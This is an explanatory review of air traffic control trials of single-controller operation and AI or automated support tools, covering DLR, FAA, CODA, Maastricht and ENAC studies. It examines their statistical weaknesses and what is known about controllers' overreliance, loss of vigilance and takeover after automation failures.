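On a scale from 1 to 10, controllers in the high-altitude sector rated their workload at 3.8 when alone and 2.8 with an associate. In the busier sector below it, the ratings were 4.1 and 3.0. Controllers in the lower sector also forgot to pass flights on to the next radio frequency more often when alone, about 13.5 times per run compared with 11.7 with an associate. Because the tools were available in both conditions, these differences show the effect of the second person much more clearly than the DLR results do. They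 suggest that removing the planner at DLR added work, which the rest of the package had to offset.

The FAA study cannot show whether the tools helped, but it shows how much the conditions of use matter. In the lower sector, radar controllers used data link about 20 times per run in moderate traffic and only 10 times in busy traffic. They said they went back to "talking and turning" when busy. The DLR controllers did not do this, perhaps because all their aircraft had data link and the simulated replies were quick.

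Controllers may also not use a tool that is switched on. Half the FAA participants never opened a conflict warning on the radar display to see the routes involved, though they may have acted on the warning itself. In sector 27, the only sector with the arrival advice, controllers rejected it in 70% of their interactions with it. A comparison with and without a tool therefore measures the effect of making it available to controllers, whether or not they use it. If half the controllers ignore the tool and the rest benefit, the average benefit will be about half of what its users gain.

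After excluding simulator faults and conflicts with unstaffed sectors, Zingale and colleagues counted four separation losses. All four happened to controllers working alone, and all came from one team during its first four test runs. Two occurred in the same run at about the same time. Fitting the participants' EEG caps took an hour, so the researchers kept the staffing the same for all four runs in a day. This team was therefore working alone while it was still new to the tests, and either could have contributed to the losses. The researchers rightly did not try to draw a statistical conclusion.

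### Whether chance could explain the DLR losses

Seven losses in 11 baseline runs against none in 14 tool runs is not quite a fair comparison, because a larger share of the baseline runs had busy traffic. The busy runs are better matched, with seven of each kind and six losses to none. If the package made no difference and the losses were independent, each loss would be equally likely to fall in a baseline run or a tool run. The probability of all six falling on the same side would be

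*p* = 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03

which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 for a significant result. The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided, so that six losses with the tools and none without would count as equally surprising.

Losses are often not independent, as the FAA study showed. One controller who misunderstands the sector may cause several, and one badly handled conflict can lead to another. A safer test counts the controllers who did better with the package. If six different controllers had one loss each in the baseline runs, *p* is still 0.03. If three controllers account for all six losses, it is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. If one controller accounts for all six, the test gives no evidence against chance. Hunger and colleagues report averages per run and do not say how the losses were spread across controllers.

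The results of the two controllers in a pair are also not independent, since a lapse by either can contribute to a loss in a baseline run. If each pair counts as one unit, and the seventh controller with the expert as another, there are only four units. Even if all four did better in the tool runs, *p* could not fall below 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

The result is also fragile because it is significant only with the 800-foot rule. Without the rule, the busy baseline runs had eight losses and the busy tool runs had two, which gives *p* = 0.11, assuming independence.

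The paper describes the lack of losses in the tool runs as "not significant but remarkable", which is fair. It also says, based on this exercise, that the concept "leads to an increase in safety", and its title begins *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*. But the conclusion says only that safety is not impaired.

In the published peer-review record, one reviewer called the title "too philosophical" and asked for a more informative one. Hunger and colleagues kept it, saying it accurately reflected their research. They told another reviewer that they had started without a theoretically grounded assumption. This weakens the claim further, because the paper reports many outcomes and any of them could have become the main finding. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant.

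The claim of "increased safety" is therefore too strong. The busy runs give some reason to hope that, in a sector none of the controllers knew, one controller with the whole package would lose separation less often than a pair without it. DLR (2025) was more careful in a summary of the wider project, referring to the potential of such concepts to increase safety.

### 308 ratings from seven people

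The researchers analysed 308 answers to the workload rating prompts and found that controllers responded significantly faster in runs with the tool (*t* = 2.56, *p* = 0.011). The number of answers makes the workload results look statistically stronger, but the test treats every answer as independent, and the answers came from 25 runs by seven controllers. If a controller was slow at one prompt because the traffic was difficult, the next answer three minutes later was probably slow too.

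A standard correction shows how much this matters. If a run contributes *m* answers and the correlation between answers in the same run is ρ, the number of answers is worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here *n* is 308 and *m* averages about 12. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the 308 answers are worth about 94. The value of *t* falls from 2.56 to about 1.4, and *p* rises to about 0.17. A correlation of only 0.05 would be enough to make the result non-significant.

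This still ignores that the same controllers worked several runs. The simplest remedy is to average each controller's response times with and without the tools, then test the seven differences. An average difference of 1.7 seconds would then be significant only if the standard deviation of those differences were below about 1.9 seconds. Zingale and colleagues used a partial version of this remedy by averaging the ratings within each run before testing them.

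Some answers are also missing. A prompt every three minutes gives at least 15 per run, or 375 over 25 runs, even counting only one controller per run. Hunger and colleagues left out unanswered prompts, and nearly a fifth of those 375 are missing from the analysis. Controllers tend to miss prompts when they are busy, so it matters whether the gaps were mainly in the baseline runs or the tool runs. The paper does not report this.

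Faster answers in this exercise may not mean lower workload. The researchers point out that controllers in the baseline runs may have been talking to the planner and looking away from the screen. In the tool runs, nobody sat next to them, and data link gave them more reason to watch the display. In the 2024 paper, the controllers' own questionnaire answers suggested a slightly higher workload in the tool runs.

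A follow-up supports this caution. In *The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload*, Hunger and Materne (2025) tested twelve controllers at two traffic levels above 80% of capacity. Controllers took significantly longer to answer the prompts when working alone, the reverse of the 2023 result. Their workload ratings again did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. The heavier traffic may explain the reversal, or the earlier result may have been due to chance.

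Hunger and Materne also found that 10% more traffic raised workload by 14% for the team and by 10% for the single controller. They count this in favour of working alone, but percentage changes in a rating are hard to interpret. If the team started at 2.0 and the single controller at 3.0, for example, the increases would be 0.28 and 0.30, so the single controller's rating would have risen slightly more.

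Böhm, Meier and colleagues write in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working* that the many new tools in the single-controller simulations had themselves added workload. This led DLR researchers to a "digital controller" that gives instructions to some of the aircraft directly. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, an announcement for a 2026 trade show, reports that controllers working with it safely handled up to 125% of declared capacity. The announcement mentions no comparison, so it does not show how much the digital controller contributed to this result.

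### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no worse"

Hunger and Materne conclude that one controller can replace two without a critical effect on workload, and the 2023 exercise led to similar conclusions about situational awareness. Both rely partly on finding no significant difference, but a small trial can easily miss a large difference.

The light traffic in the 2023 exercise is an extreme example. Counting every separation loss, however slight, there was one in the four baseline runs and three in the seven tool runs. The difference is far from statistically significant. If the true rate with the package is *r* times the rate without it, each loss has a probability of 7*r* / (7*r* + 4) of falling in a tool run. At 95% confidence, and assuming independence, the data rule out only values of *r* above about 44, so these runs alone cannot exclude even an implausibly large increase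 in losses.

In a non-inferiority test, researchers set a margin before the trial, which is the largest deterioration they would accept. After the trial, they calculate how bad the true effect could plausibly be. If that worst case is within the margin, they can conclude that the new arrangement is not unacceptably worse.

The height errors in busy traffic can serve as an example. The average fell from 10 per run to 9.3, so the difference *d* is −0.7. Suppose that the margin is two extra errors per run. The test also needs the standard deviation *s* of the seven controllers' individual differences. The paper does not report it, so assume that it is 3. The upper limit at 95% confidence is

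*d* + 1.94 × *s*/√7 = −0.7 + 1.94 × 3/√7 ≈ 1.5

where 1.94 is the standard value for seven controllers in a one-sided test. The limit is below 2, so the package passes. If *s* were 4, the limit would be 2.2 and the package would fail. An ordinary test would report "no significant difference" in both cases.

A stricter margin needs a much larger trial. If *s* is 3 and the package really makes no difference, a trial needs about 15 controllers for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of two errors, and nearly 60 with a margin of one.

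The choice of outcome matters as much as the margin. In this example, the package passes on total height errors even though errors of more than 1,000 feet increased. A provider that cares most about those larger errors should set a separate, tighter margin for them. It should also base the margin on how many extra errors the neighbouring sectors could safely handle, rather than work back from the number of controllers available.

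A trial can also pass such a test because the work was too easy. If traffic is so light that nobody makes mistakes in either condition, the difference will be close to zero even if the tool is poor. The DLR controllers' average rating of 2.4 suggests that their work was not very demanding. Their ratings did rise clearly between 40% and 80% traffic, so the trial would probably have detected an increase in workload as large as the one caused by doubling the traffic, but it could have missed a smaller one.

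## What trials of AI tools have found

An AI tool can do part of the work on every flight, or all of the work on some flights. In the doctoral thesis *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (Delft University of Technology), De Rooij (2025) favours giving whole flights to the software. When software takes over one function after another for all flights, controllers risk losing awareness, skill and interest in the job, and both the controller and the software work on every aircraft. Dividing up the flights at least makes clear whether the controller or the software is in charge of each one. EUROCONTROL's plans for its Maastricht centre follow this approach.

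Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly in small trials. Several trials had no baseline run, so they are better evidence of what kind of help controllers like than of whether it helps.

### CODA's trial, with a controller playing the AI

CODA, the prototype that measures the controller's mental state, proposes flights for an AI to handle. CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) explains how. One program estimates how likely the controller is to carry out each kind of task on each flight in the next five minutes. Every minute, a second program predicts the controller's workload, stress and fatigue as low, medium or high, and vigilance as low or high. An eight-electrode EEG headset and a sensor for heart activity and skin conductance measure the controller's current state on the same scales. CODA then uses a simple rule to choose when to propose a handover, between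 five and two minutes before the flight enters the sector.

The final trial took place in Madrid on 17–21 March 2025, with four controllers. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes three traffic patterns: a steady build-up, a gradual fall after a busy phase, and two sudden peaks. The project's name for the second pattern, "Baseline Perturbation", refers to the traffic, not to a baseline run. At the lower of two levels of autonomy, the controller had to approve each handover. At the higher level, the system assigned flights by itself and the controller could take them back.

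Bonelli reports better vigilance and situational awareness, less stress and fatigue, and no significant change in mental workload. Safety did not decline in normal traffic, and there were fewer conflicts at peak times. Efficiency improved slightly, with no measurable effect on costs or on the number of flights through the sector. The presentation gives no figures for these results. It also does not describe a run without CODA, so it is unclear what the improvements are measured against.

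The project did not build the AI that was supposed to handle the flights. According to the platform description, a second controller at another console played its role, with a copy of the screen that showed which flights the participant had handed over. This is a sensible way to try out an idea before paying for the software, but it cannot show how well an AI would control the flights or how controllers would deal with its mistakes.

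The Madrid trial also put a second trained person in the sector. In the FAA study by Zingale and colleagues, a second controller lowered workload ratings by about one point on a ten-point scale. If the Madrid trial compared this arrangement with a controller working alone, conflicts at peak times might well have fallen simply because a colleague took some of the traffic, regardless of how the flights were chosen.

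The simulator became unstable when connected live to CODA, so the team built a tablet app for entering the controller's actions by hand. They also planned to run the task predictor beforehand to select the flights that CODA would propose. The controller's measured state could then affect when CODA stepped in, but would have little effect on which flights it offered. To find out whether measuring the controller's state adds anything, the researchers would have to compare CODA with a system that offers the same flights at fixed or random times. The earlier EEG trial by Aricò and colleagues did not test this either.

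Bonelli writes that the predictions for workload and fatigue agreed reasonably well with expectations, while those for stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little. Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues (2026) describe their results in *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States* as only a partial validation of the model's parameters. Inaccurate predictions of vigilance are a particular concern for a system that hands over flights, because a controller with fewer flights may become less vigilant.

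The project's own accounts disagree about workload. Bonelli reports no significant change, and attributes this to the time controllers needed to learn the system and the need to monitor the flights they had given away. A CODA notice about deliverable D6.3, the project's final validation report, instead reports "improvements in workload, stress, and fatigue". The notice covers a workshop and a small simulation as well as the final trial, and does not specify which of them improved workload. Bonelli's account is the better guide to the Madrid trial because it deals with that trial specifically and gives reasons for the result.

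Even so, it is weak evidence that workload stayed the same. With four controllers, a paired test finds a significant change only if the average change is at least

3.18 / √4 ≈ 1.6

times the standard deviation of the individual changes, where 3.18 is the standard value for four people in a two-sided test. Suppose that this standard deviation is 0.5 on a five-point scale. An average fall of 0.7 points, which would matter in practice, would then count as "no significant change".

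Bonelli also combines brain and body signals, questionnaires and simulator logs into an index, and calls it a strong indicator of how well the controller and the AI work together. The presentation includes no separate measure of collaboration to check the index against. As with the NASA-TLX, a single total can also hide changes in opposite directions among its components.

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) calls the Madrid results preliminary and warns against treating CODA's expected benefit as a demonstrated gain in capacity. It also restricts CODA to non-critical support tasks and leaves separation and conflict resolution entirely to the controller. The Madrid prototype handed complete flights over to the automation, partly because of the simulator's technical limits. Handing over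 a complete flight is hard to do without also handing over some of the work of separating it from other aircraft, so the trial seems to have given the automation more responsibility than the project now describes.

### Which flights controllers hand over

CODA mainly concerns when a controller needs relief, while De Rooij's experiments with Maastricht controllers looked at which flights to hand over to automation. That automation followed fixed rules and did not learn from data.

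In the first experiment, six controllers each worked alone for 95 minutes. There were 104 flights in total and up to 30 at once, in an area where Maastricht controllers would normally handle 20 to 25. Colours on the display suggested whether the controller or the automation should take each flight, but the controllers made the choice and could change it at any time. The automation could change an aircraft's height, but not turn it or shorten its route. It resolved conflicts between two of its own flights, but the controller had to resolve any conflict between one of its flights and one of the controller's.

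De Rooij, Borst and colleagues (2021) report in *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation en-Route* that the controllers mostly ignored the suggestions. They trusted the automation and gave it most of the flights, but usually after putting the aircraft on a direct path with no conflicts. They tended to keep the flights that needed a change of level or an unusual route. This pattern may partly reflect the automation's limits, since controllers had to give pilots shorter routes themselves.

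Each controller received suggestions based on a different rule, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a rule from the controller's own preferences. However, most of the six rejected splitting the airspace between the controller and the automation. They preferred to divide flights according to how the flights affected one another.

A later experiment supports that preference. De Rooij added one flight at a time to snapshots of real traffic and asked controllers to rate how complex each flight was. Their ratings differed, but they reliably agreed on which flights were the simplest and the most complex. The ratings depended most on whether the flight might come near others. A tool may therefore not need a separate rule for each controller to pick out easy flights, although controllers may still differ in how many they want to give away.

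The last and most realistic experiment compared two ways of dividing flights between the controller and the automation. The simpler one divided them by traffic flow. It gave the automation every flight that had to change height by less than 5,000 feet (36% of the traffic), plus arrivals at Amsterdam (8%) and departures from there (7%), for a total of 51%.

The alternative method divided flights by their predicted interactions. A simulation run in advance predicted where each flight would go if nobody intervened to prevent conflicts, and identified pairs that would pass within about 10 NM of each other in the next eight minutes. The method assigned both flights in each pair to either the controller or the automation, so that whichever had to resolve the conflict could move either aircraft. About half of the flights again went to the automation.

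Fourteen controllers, all licensed for the Brussels sectors, worked the same 25 minutes of traffic once with each arrangement, and half started with each. They could not take flights back from the automation, but it warned them of conflicts between its flights and theirs up to eight minutes ahead. The controllers preferred the division by interaction, which also made the traffic slightly more efficient. De Rooij had predicted that this division would lower workload too, but the thesis's summary does not list lower workload among the benefits.

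The analysis covers only the first 20 minutes. In the last five minutes, a group of flights from London all had to climb by more than 5,000 feet, so the flow rule assigned them to the controller. The controller's share of the traffic rose to 63%, compared with 46% under the other arrangement. Excluding those minutes makes the comparison fairer in one way, because the controller then handled a similar number of flights under both arrangements. But it also hides a practical weakness of the flow rule, which can give the controller many difficult flights at once.

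Neither experiment on sharing flights included a run without automation, so they cannot show whether sharing is better than ordinary control. The conditions were also much simpler than real work. Eight controllers in four sectors handled this traffic when it flew in September 2023. One controller could manage it in the simulator partly because automation handled half the flights, but also because there were no radio calls and little coordination with neighbouring sectors.

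### What controllers would trust an assistant with

A Swedish workshop suggests why controllers may prefer to resolve conflicts themselves. In *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025), two controllers tried two versions of a simulated assistant and then discussed them with colleagues. One version coordinated a route that passed close to the sector's border. The controllers thought this was workable, although it showed them too much detail about traffic in another sector.

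In the other version, the assistant offered to take charge of an aircraft that had to cross the paths of three others. The controllers were much more doubtful about this. Any of the four pilots might ask for a new route at any moment, which could spoil the assistant's plan, and the controllers did not know how it would react. They also worried that they would lose their skills if the assistant dealt with most situations and passed only the hardest ones back. They wanted to know which factors the assistant would take into account and how it would adapt if another aircraft changed course, and did not need a detailed picture of a conflict they already knew about.

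During the workshop, the group designed a third version. A flight from Norway to Poland might have to wait up to 30 minutes before it can take a direct route that avoids a restricted area. The controller would ask the assistant to keep checking and report when the route became available, then spend about ten seconds checking that route for conflicts. The participants trusted the assistant to check for restricted areas but not for conflicts.

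The workshop measured neither workload nor safety, and two controllers trying a prototype cannot represent the profession, but the reasons they gave are useful. A conflict between four aircraft is hard to hand over because the solution depends on what all of them do next, whereas a restricted area stays where it is. The researchers suggest another possible reason, which is that the controllers were more cautious about a safety task than an efficiency task.

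### Advice with and without an explanation

When a tool only gives advice, the controller has to judge each suggestion. An explanation might make this easier, or it might clutter the screen. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of explanations on 21 people at the French aviation school ENAC. Eleven were instructors or former controllers, with an average of 15 years' experience, and ten were students at the end of their training.

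The tool was a genetic algorithm, an optimisation method that repeatedly changes and combines possible solutions, keeping mostly the better ones. It favoured solutions with no conflict, short routes and few turns. In the plain version, participants saw the recommended routes, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The explained version added a heat map of the routes the algorithm had explored, with green for areas where aircraft would stay more than 7 NM apart and red for areas where they would not. For example, when the tool suggested a right turn, a participant could see that the aircraft should not turn left.

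Each participant tried both versions in random order, with a warm-up before each measured scenario. Both versions included the AI's advice, so the study can show what the heat map added to the advice, but not whether the advice itself made the work easier.

The researchers estimated workload from the ratio of theta to alpha waves in the EEG, which should rise as the work gets harder. They used another EEG measure to assess acceptance and questionnaires to assess everything else.

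| Measure | Effect of the heat map | Experts compared with students |
|---|---|---|
| EEG workload | Lower (p = 0.034) | No significant difference (p = 0.454) |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher (p = 0.048) | Students more willing (p = 0.002) |
| Expected effect on their own work | No significant difference (p = 0.620) | Students expected more (p < 0.001) |
| EEG acceptance | No significant difference (p = 0.070) | No significant difference (p = 0.094) |

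The published analysis implies that the EEG workload ratio fell by an average of about 0.17 with the heat map, a modest reduction compared with the standard deviation between participants of about 0.68. If the individual changes were normally distributed, about seven in ten participants would have had a lower reading with the heat map and the rest a higher one.

Neither of the heat map's two significant effects would remain significant under the simplest correction for multiple tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125 for four outcomes. A lower reading may mean that the heat map made the advice easier to check, or that participants checked it less carefully because it looked convincing. The published results don't report how often participants accepted bad advice, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

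In interviews, the experts ended up preferring the plain version, which they found quick and familiar. They worried that the heat map would hide important information on a busy screen. Students were open to both. Participants generally thought the heat map more useful for training and planning than for live traffic. These comments are hard to reconcile with the questionnaire, where explanation increased both groups' willingness to use the tool, but people can like a display in an experiment and still not want to use it during a shift.

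Maastricht already uses a similar display, according to de Rooij. Since 2024 it has shown controllers which combinations of height and heading will be free of conflict for the next eight minutes, without recommending one.

The JARVIS project, which has also tested conflict advice with controllers, is developing separate assistants for pilots, controllers and airport operators. DLR (2025) reported on the pilot assistant, but those findings cannot replace results from controllers.

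### How control turns into monitoring

Bonelli's explanation for the unchanged workload in Madrid, that controllers had to monitor the flights they had handed over, would apply to any system that shares flights between controllers and automation. The sector with twelve aircraft has 66 pairs that could come into conflict. If the automation takes *k* of the flights and, as in de Rooij's experiments, resolves conflicts only between those flights, it covers *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and the controller remains responsible for the rest.

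| Flights handed over | Pairs the automation covers | Pairs left to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 66 |
| 3 | 3 | 63 |
| 6 | 15 | 51 |
| 9 | 36 | 30 |

Assigning 6 of 12 flights to the automation might halve the number of instructions the controller has to issue, but it reduces the number of pairs of aircraft that could conflict by less than a quarter, from 66 to 51. In 36 of those 51 pairs, the controller handles one aircraft and the automation handles the other. These pairs may be harder than ordinary ones, because the controller has to guess what the automation will do and may be able to move only one of the aircraft.

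The count exaggerates the problem, since an experienced controller dismisses most pairs at a glance. The division of flights matters most for the few pairs that do come close. If there are six such pairs and the automation takes half the flights at random, about three will be mixed, with one flight handled by the automation and the other by the controller. De Rooij's division by interaction is meant to reduce that number to zero, which probably explains why controllers liked it. Some mixed pairs can still occur, because a pilot may ask for a new route after the flights have been divided.

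The extra work of learning the system should fade with practice, but controllers would still need to monitor its flights for as long as they are responsible for what the automation does. A trial could separate the two effects by repeating the measurements over several weeks, but the Madrid trial was too short for this, at one week.

The third Swedish version reverses the roles, so the software monitors and the controller makes any decisions. In theory, this replaces up to half an hour of repeated checks with two short exchanges. The trial by Aricò and colleagues also left decisions to the controllers and only simplified their display, and its EEG workload index fell in busy periods. This is too little evidence to establish a rule, but it suggests that workload is more likely to fall when a tool monitors for the controller than when it acts and leaves the controller to monitor.

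### Busy traffic and experienced controllers

The benefits of these tools seem to depend on how busy traffic is. In Madrid, conflicts fell during traffic peaks, while safety stayed about the same in normal traffic. This is plausible, because a tool has nothing to improve when a controller already resolves every conflict in light traffic. Participants at ENAC saw little use for advice on a simple conflict between two aircraft but thought it might help with several aircraft at once. In the DLR single-controller exercise, nearly all the baseline losses of separation occurred in the busier traffic.

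But busy controllers also have the least time to deal with a tool. In the FAA study, some went back from data link to radio when traffic was heavy. A system that needs the controller's approval before it takes over a flight may fail in the same way, because its request would arrive when the controller is too busy to read it.

Designers can avoid this by letting the system act unless the controller objects, as CODA does at its higher level of autonomy. The Swedish assistant also took a default action if the controller did not respond in time. This saves the controller a decision, but a controller who misses a handover then looks the same as one who agrees with it. Trials should record whether controllers know which flights they are still responsible for, especially at the peaks. The yellow circles that marked the AI's flights in Madrid probably helped, but they do not prove that controllers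 noticed which flights the AI had.

Experience affected attitudes more clearly than it affected measured workload. The experts at ENAC were less willing to use the tool than the students, and felt its algorithm did not fully capture their strategies, such as sharing delays fairly between flights. Some students began to doubt their own solutions when the tool proposed something different. The experts were also 19 years older on average, so age may explain the difference as much as skill does.

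The Maastricht controllers in de Rooij's first experiment had almost 15 years' experience on average and still handed over most of their flights to automation. This is most likely because they could choose the flights, sort out the route first and take a flight back whenever they liked, whereas the experts at ENAC had to judge a finished solution to a conflict. Experienced controllers may object more to being given someone else's plan than to automation itself.

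The heat map lowered workload, as measured by EEG, by almost the same amount in experts and students, but the trial was too small to show whether experience affects the benefit. It had 21 participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about −0.3 to 0.3. A difference of 0.3 would be almost twice the average effect, so one group could have benefited substantially and the other not at all.

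## When the tool is wrong, fails or hands work back

A trial in which the tool never fails cannot show what happens when it does. If a detector misses a share *q* of conflicts and the controller overlooks a share *m* of those, the share that both miss is *q* × *m*. When the detector finds every conflict during the trial, *q* is zero, so the product is zero whatever *m* is, and a controller who has stopped looking at the radar gets the same score as one who checks every pair of aircraft.

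The published results from Madrid and ENAC leave *m* unknown. The DLR exercise did include data-link failures, but the system marked them on the screen. A silent error is harder to deal with because nothing on the screen prompts the controller to look.

### One missed pair

Take aircraft A and B again, which will pass 3.3 NM apart in about 15 minutes. This time the controller has a conflict detector that has flagged every conflict for the past hour. It misses this one because the controller cleared B onto a new route by radio and nobody entered the change in the computer.

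Reliance means using a tool's output in place of one's own check. A controller who sees no alert and turns to another problem is relying on the detector. This is often sensible, since a tool saves little work if the controller repeats everything it does. Overreliance means trusting the tool more than its record or known limits justify. A controller who changes B's route and then doesn't check B is overrelying on the detector if training explained that it uses only the routes in the computer. Without that explanation, the same behaviour would be reasonable, and the fault would lie with the training or the design.

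A controller may also miss the pair because attention has faded. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) defines vigilance as the ability to stay focused and alert over prolonged periods. Its decline over time is called the vigilance decrement. The paper cites a study in which people's detection of targets fell by 15% within 30 minutes of a monotonous task. A controller in this state may still scan the display but look at A and B without registering that they will meet. This can happen on a quiet night with no tool, so it does not depend on trusting one.

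Controllers are out of the loop when they are no longer involved enough in the work to take it over readily. If a colleague points out the pair with five minutes to go, a controller who was merely looking elsewhere can turn B almost at once, but one who is out of the loop must first work out which route B is on, what instructions the software has already sent and whether another aircraft is in the way. Sebastiani and colleagues describe the vigilance decrement as a major cause of this, but an alert controller can also be out of the loop if the software gives instructions without showing them clearly.

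These problems often occur together but need different remedies. Better information about the tool's limits may reduce overreliance, while shorter periods on duty help more with fading attention. Researchers can partly distinguish the problems in a trial. If controllers miss more conflicts late in a session even without the tool, fading attention is a likely cause. If they notice conflicts promptly but take a long time to resolve them, they are more likely to be out of the loop.

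### Monitoring compared with controlling

Much of the experimental evidence dates from plans for "Free Flight", under which pilots would have taken over responsibility for keeping their aircraft apart, while controllers monitored the traffic and stepped in when necessary. In 2001, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman published an experiment on the possible drawbacks of this change. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, an unofficial set of notes on their paper, describes the design and results.

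According to the notes, 14 certified controllers took part, although the paper's abstract gives 18. Each worked with an average of either 11 or 17 aircraft, once in control and once as a monitor. When in control, they found conflicts and resolved them by instructing the aircraft. As monitors, they only clicked a button to report each conflict. The researchers reused the traffic but disguised it by rotating the sector and changing the call signs.

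Controllers reported conflicts an average of 251 seconds in advance when in control and 197 seconds in advance when monitoring. The whole difference came from heavy traffic, where monitoring delayed detection by almost two minutes. Monitoring did not delay detection in moderate traffic, and if the averages weight the two traffic levels equally, controllers gave about ten seconds more warning there when monitoring than when in control.

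A less detailed trial could easily have overlooked this delay. Controllers missed 65% of conflicts in heavy traffic and 15% in moderate traffic, but neither the share missed nor their workload differed significantly between controlling and monitoring. They remembered aircraft heights poorly in both roles, with 17% correct when controlling and 6% when monitoring, a difference of borderline significance.

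The miss rate in heavy traffic suggests that the task was extremely hard, perhaps because the controllers were not used to aircraft flying without fixed routes. They were also monitoring the decisions of simulated pilots, and people may check software more or less carefully than they check other people. The experiment is good evidence that a controller with nothing to decide can be slower to notice a problem, but the two-minute figure may not apply to a modern AI tool.

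In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied how people take over when a system fails, using a navigation task automated by an expert system. Low situational awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept over the task.

### Conflict aids that are usually right

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts. In one experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower workload with it. In the other the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. The first experiment alone would have supported recommending the aid.

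The FAA wanted to know how accurate a conflict aid must be to help. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies of imperfect aids, in tasks ranging from air traffic control to baggage screening. They estimated that an aid improves performance if more than about 65% of its responses are correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. Even this wide range depends heavily on two studies by the same research group, the only ones in which an aid made average performance worse.

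Rein and colleagues included only studies whose participants had seen the aid make mistakes in training or at least knew that it could, so the estimate doesn't cover a controller whose trusted detector fails for the first time.

A conflict detector's "percent correct" also depends on whether harmless pairs count. Suppose that 3 of a sector's 66 pairs are in conflict, and the detector finds two of them and raises no false alarms. It classifies 65 of the 66 pairs correctly, or 98%, but if harmless pairs do not count, it gets only two out of three. The FAA's own conflict detector scored above the whole confidence interval when analysts gave it credit for a large set of harmless pairs that it had correctly ignored, and below the whole interval when they gave it none.

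An aid can also do harm while it works correctly. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, investigated losses of separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 in which the detection tool had worked as designed. Their eye-tracking study of controllers at work gives tentative evidence that examining the tool's potential conflicts may leave less time to find others. Examining ten alerts for six seconds each takes a minute, about as long as one full scan of the sector.

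### Whether more automation makes takeovers harder

A tool that proposes or sends an instruction, as well as pointing out a conflict, takes away the controller's work of finding a solution, along with some of the knowledge that comes from doing it. General Aviation News (2009) describes an experiment by Arathi Sethumadhavan, who trained 72 people on a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. When the automation failed, those who had worked with more of it were less able to detect impending collisions.

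Johnson (2025) still relies on a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues for the general pattern that more automation improves routine work but makes recovery from failure worse. Onnasch's team ranked the versions of automation in each of 18 experiments from least to most automated and checked whether performance followed the same order. A rank correlation of 1 would mean performance always improved with more automation, and −1 that it always got worse. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed (nine experiments).

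The correlation after a breakdown was −0.90 among experiments that compared help in understanding a situation to help in choosing what to do. This is weak evidence that it matters whether a tool recommends actions, because the individual results indicate that only two of the six experiments in this comparison measured performance after a breakdown. One research group carried out both, and it included two of the meta-analysis's authors. It is still sensible to look for problems when a tool goes from detecting to advising.

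The pooled experiments are also weak evidence about controllers in particular, because most tested students. The meta-analysis counts Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiments as showing no effect of more automation on any measure, because its method scores differences that are not statistically significant as ties. Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly, doubting that such results can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, where behaviour emerges from the whole. For a control room, the meta-analysis is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how badly a takeover will go.

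One possible compromise is to automate only part of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved. Onnasch and colleagues found no level that brought benefits without drawbacks, but they recommend keeping people partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions if having to take over from the automation is a serious concern.

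A controller who has spotted the problem must still decide whether to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on a future system in which the controller manages only exceptions, and explored this dilemma with them. If the software is responsible for aircraft A and B, a controller who acts early may disrupt a solution it was about to apply. But waiting rules out the gentler options. For example, slowing B by 20 knots preserves 5 NM of separation only if B slows at least 7.3 minutes before A reaches the crossing point.

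### Changing the automation when attention fades

If controllers lose attention because they have too little to do, software could detect this and give them more work. This approach uses EEG to re-engage an idle controller, whereas CODA uses it mainly to relieve a busy one. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) tested the approach in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* on 14 professional Italian controllers, all men, with an average age of 45.

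The controllers supervised simulated arrivals and departures based on traffic at Munich airport, with about 100 aircraft in each 45-minute run. Software calculated and sent most instructions to arriving aircraft, and the controllers were to intervene only if aircraft were in danger of losing separation. In the baseline run, the automation stayed at its highest level throughout. In the other run, the system chose between high and low automation every five minutes, depending on the EEG, so the baseline was, unusually, the more automated run.

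At the low level, controllers had to accept each aircraft by hand, their sector grew larger, and questions about the traffic appeared on the screen. The system also tracked their eyes and highlighted any aircraft that had flown 1.5 NM since they last looked at it (27 seconds at 200 knots).

| Result | Automation always high | Automation adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Average EEG vigilance index (0 is low, 1 is high) | 0.42 | 0.51 |
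| Share of time in "low vigilance" | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in the index from the first five minutes to the last | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| NASA-TLX workload score | 38 | 43 |

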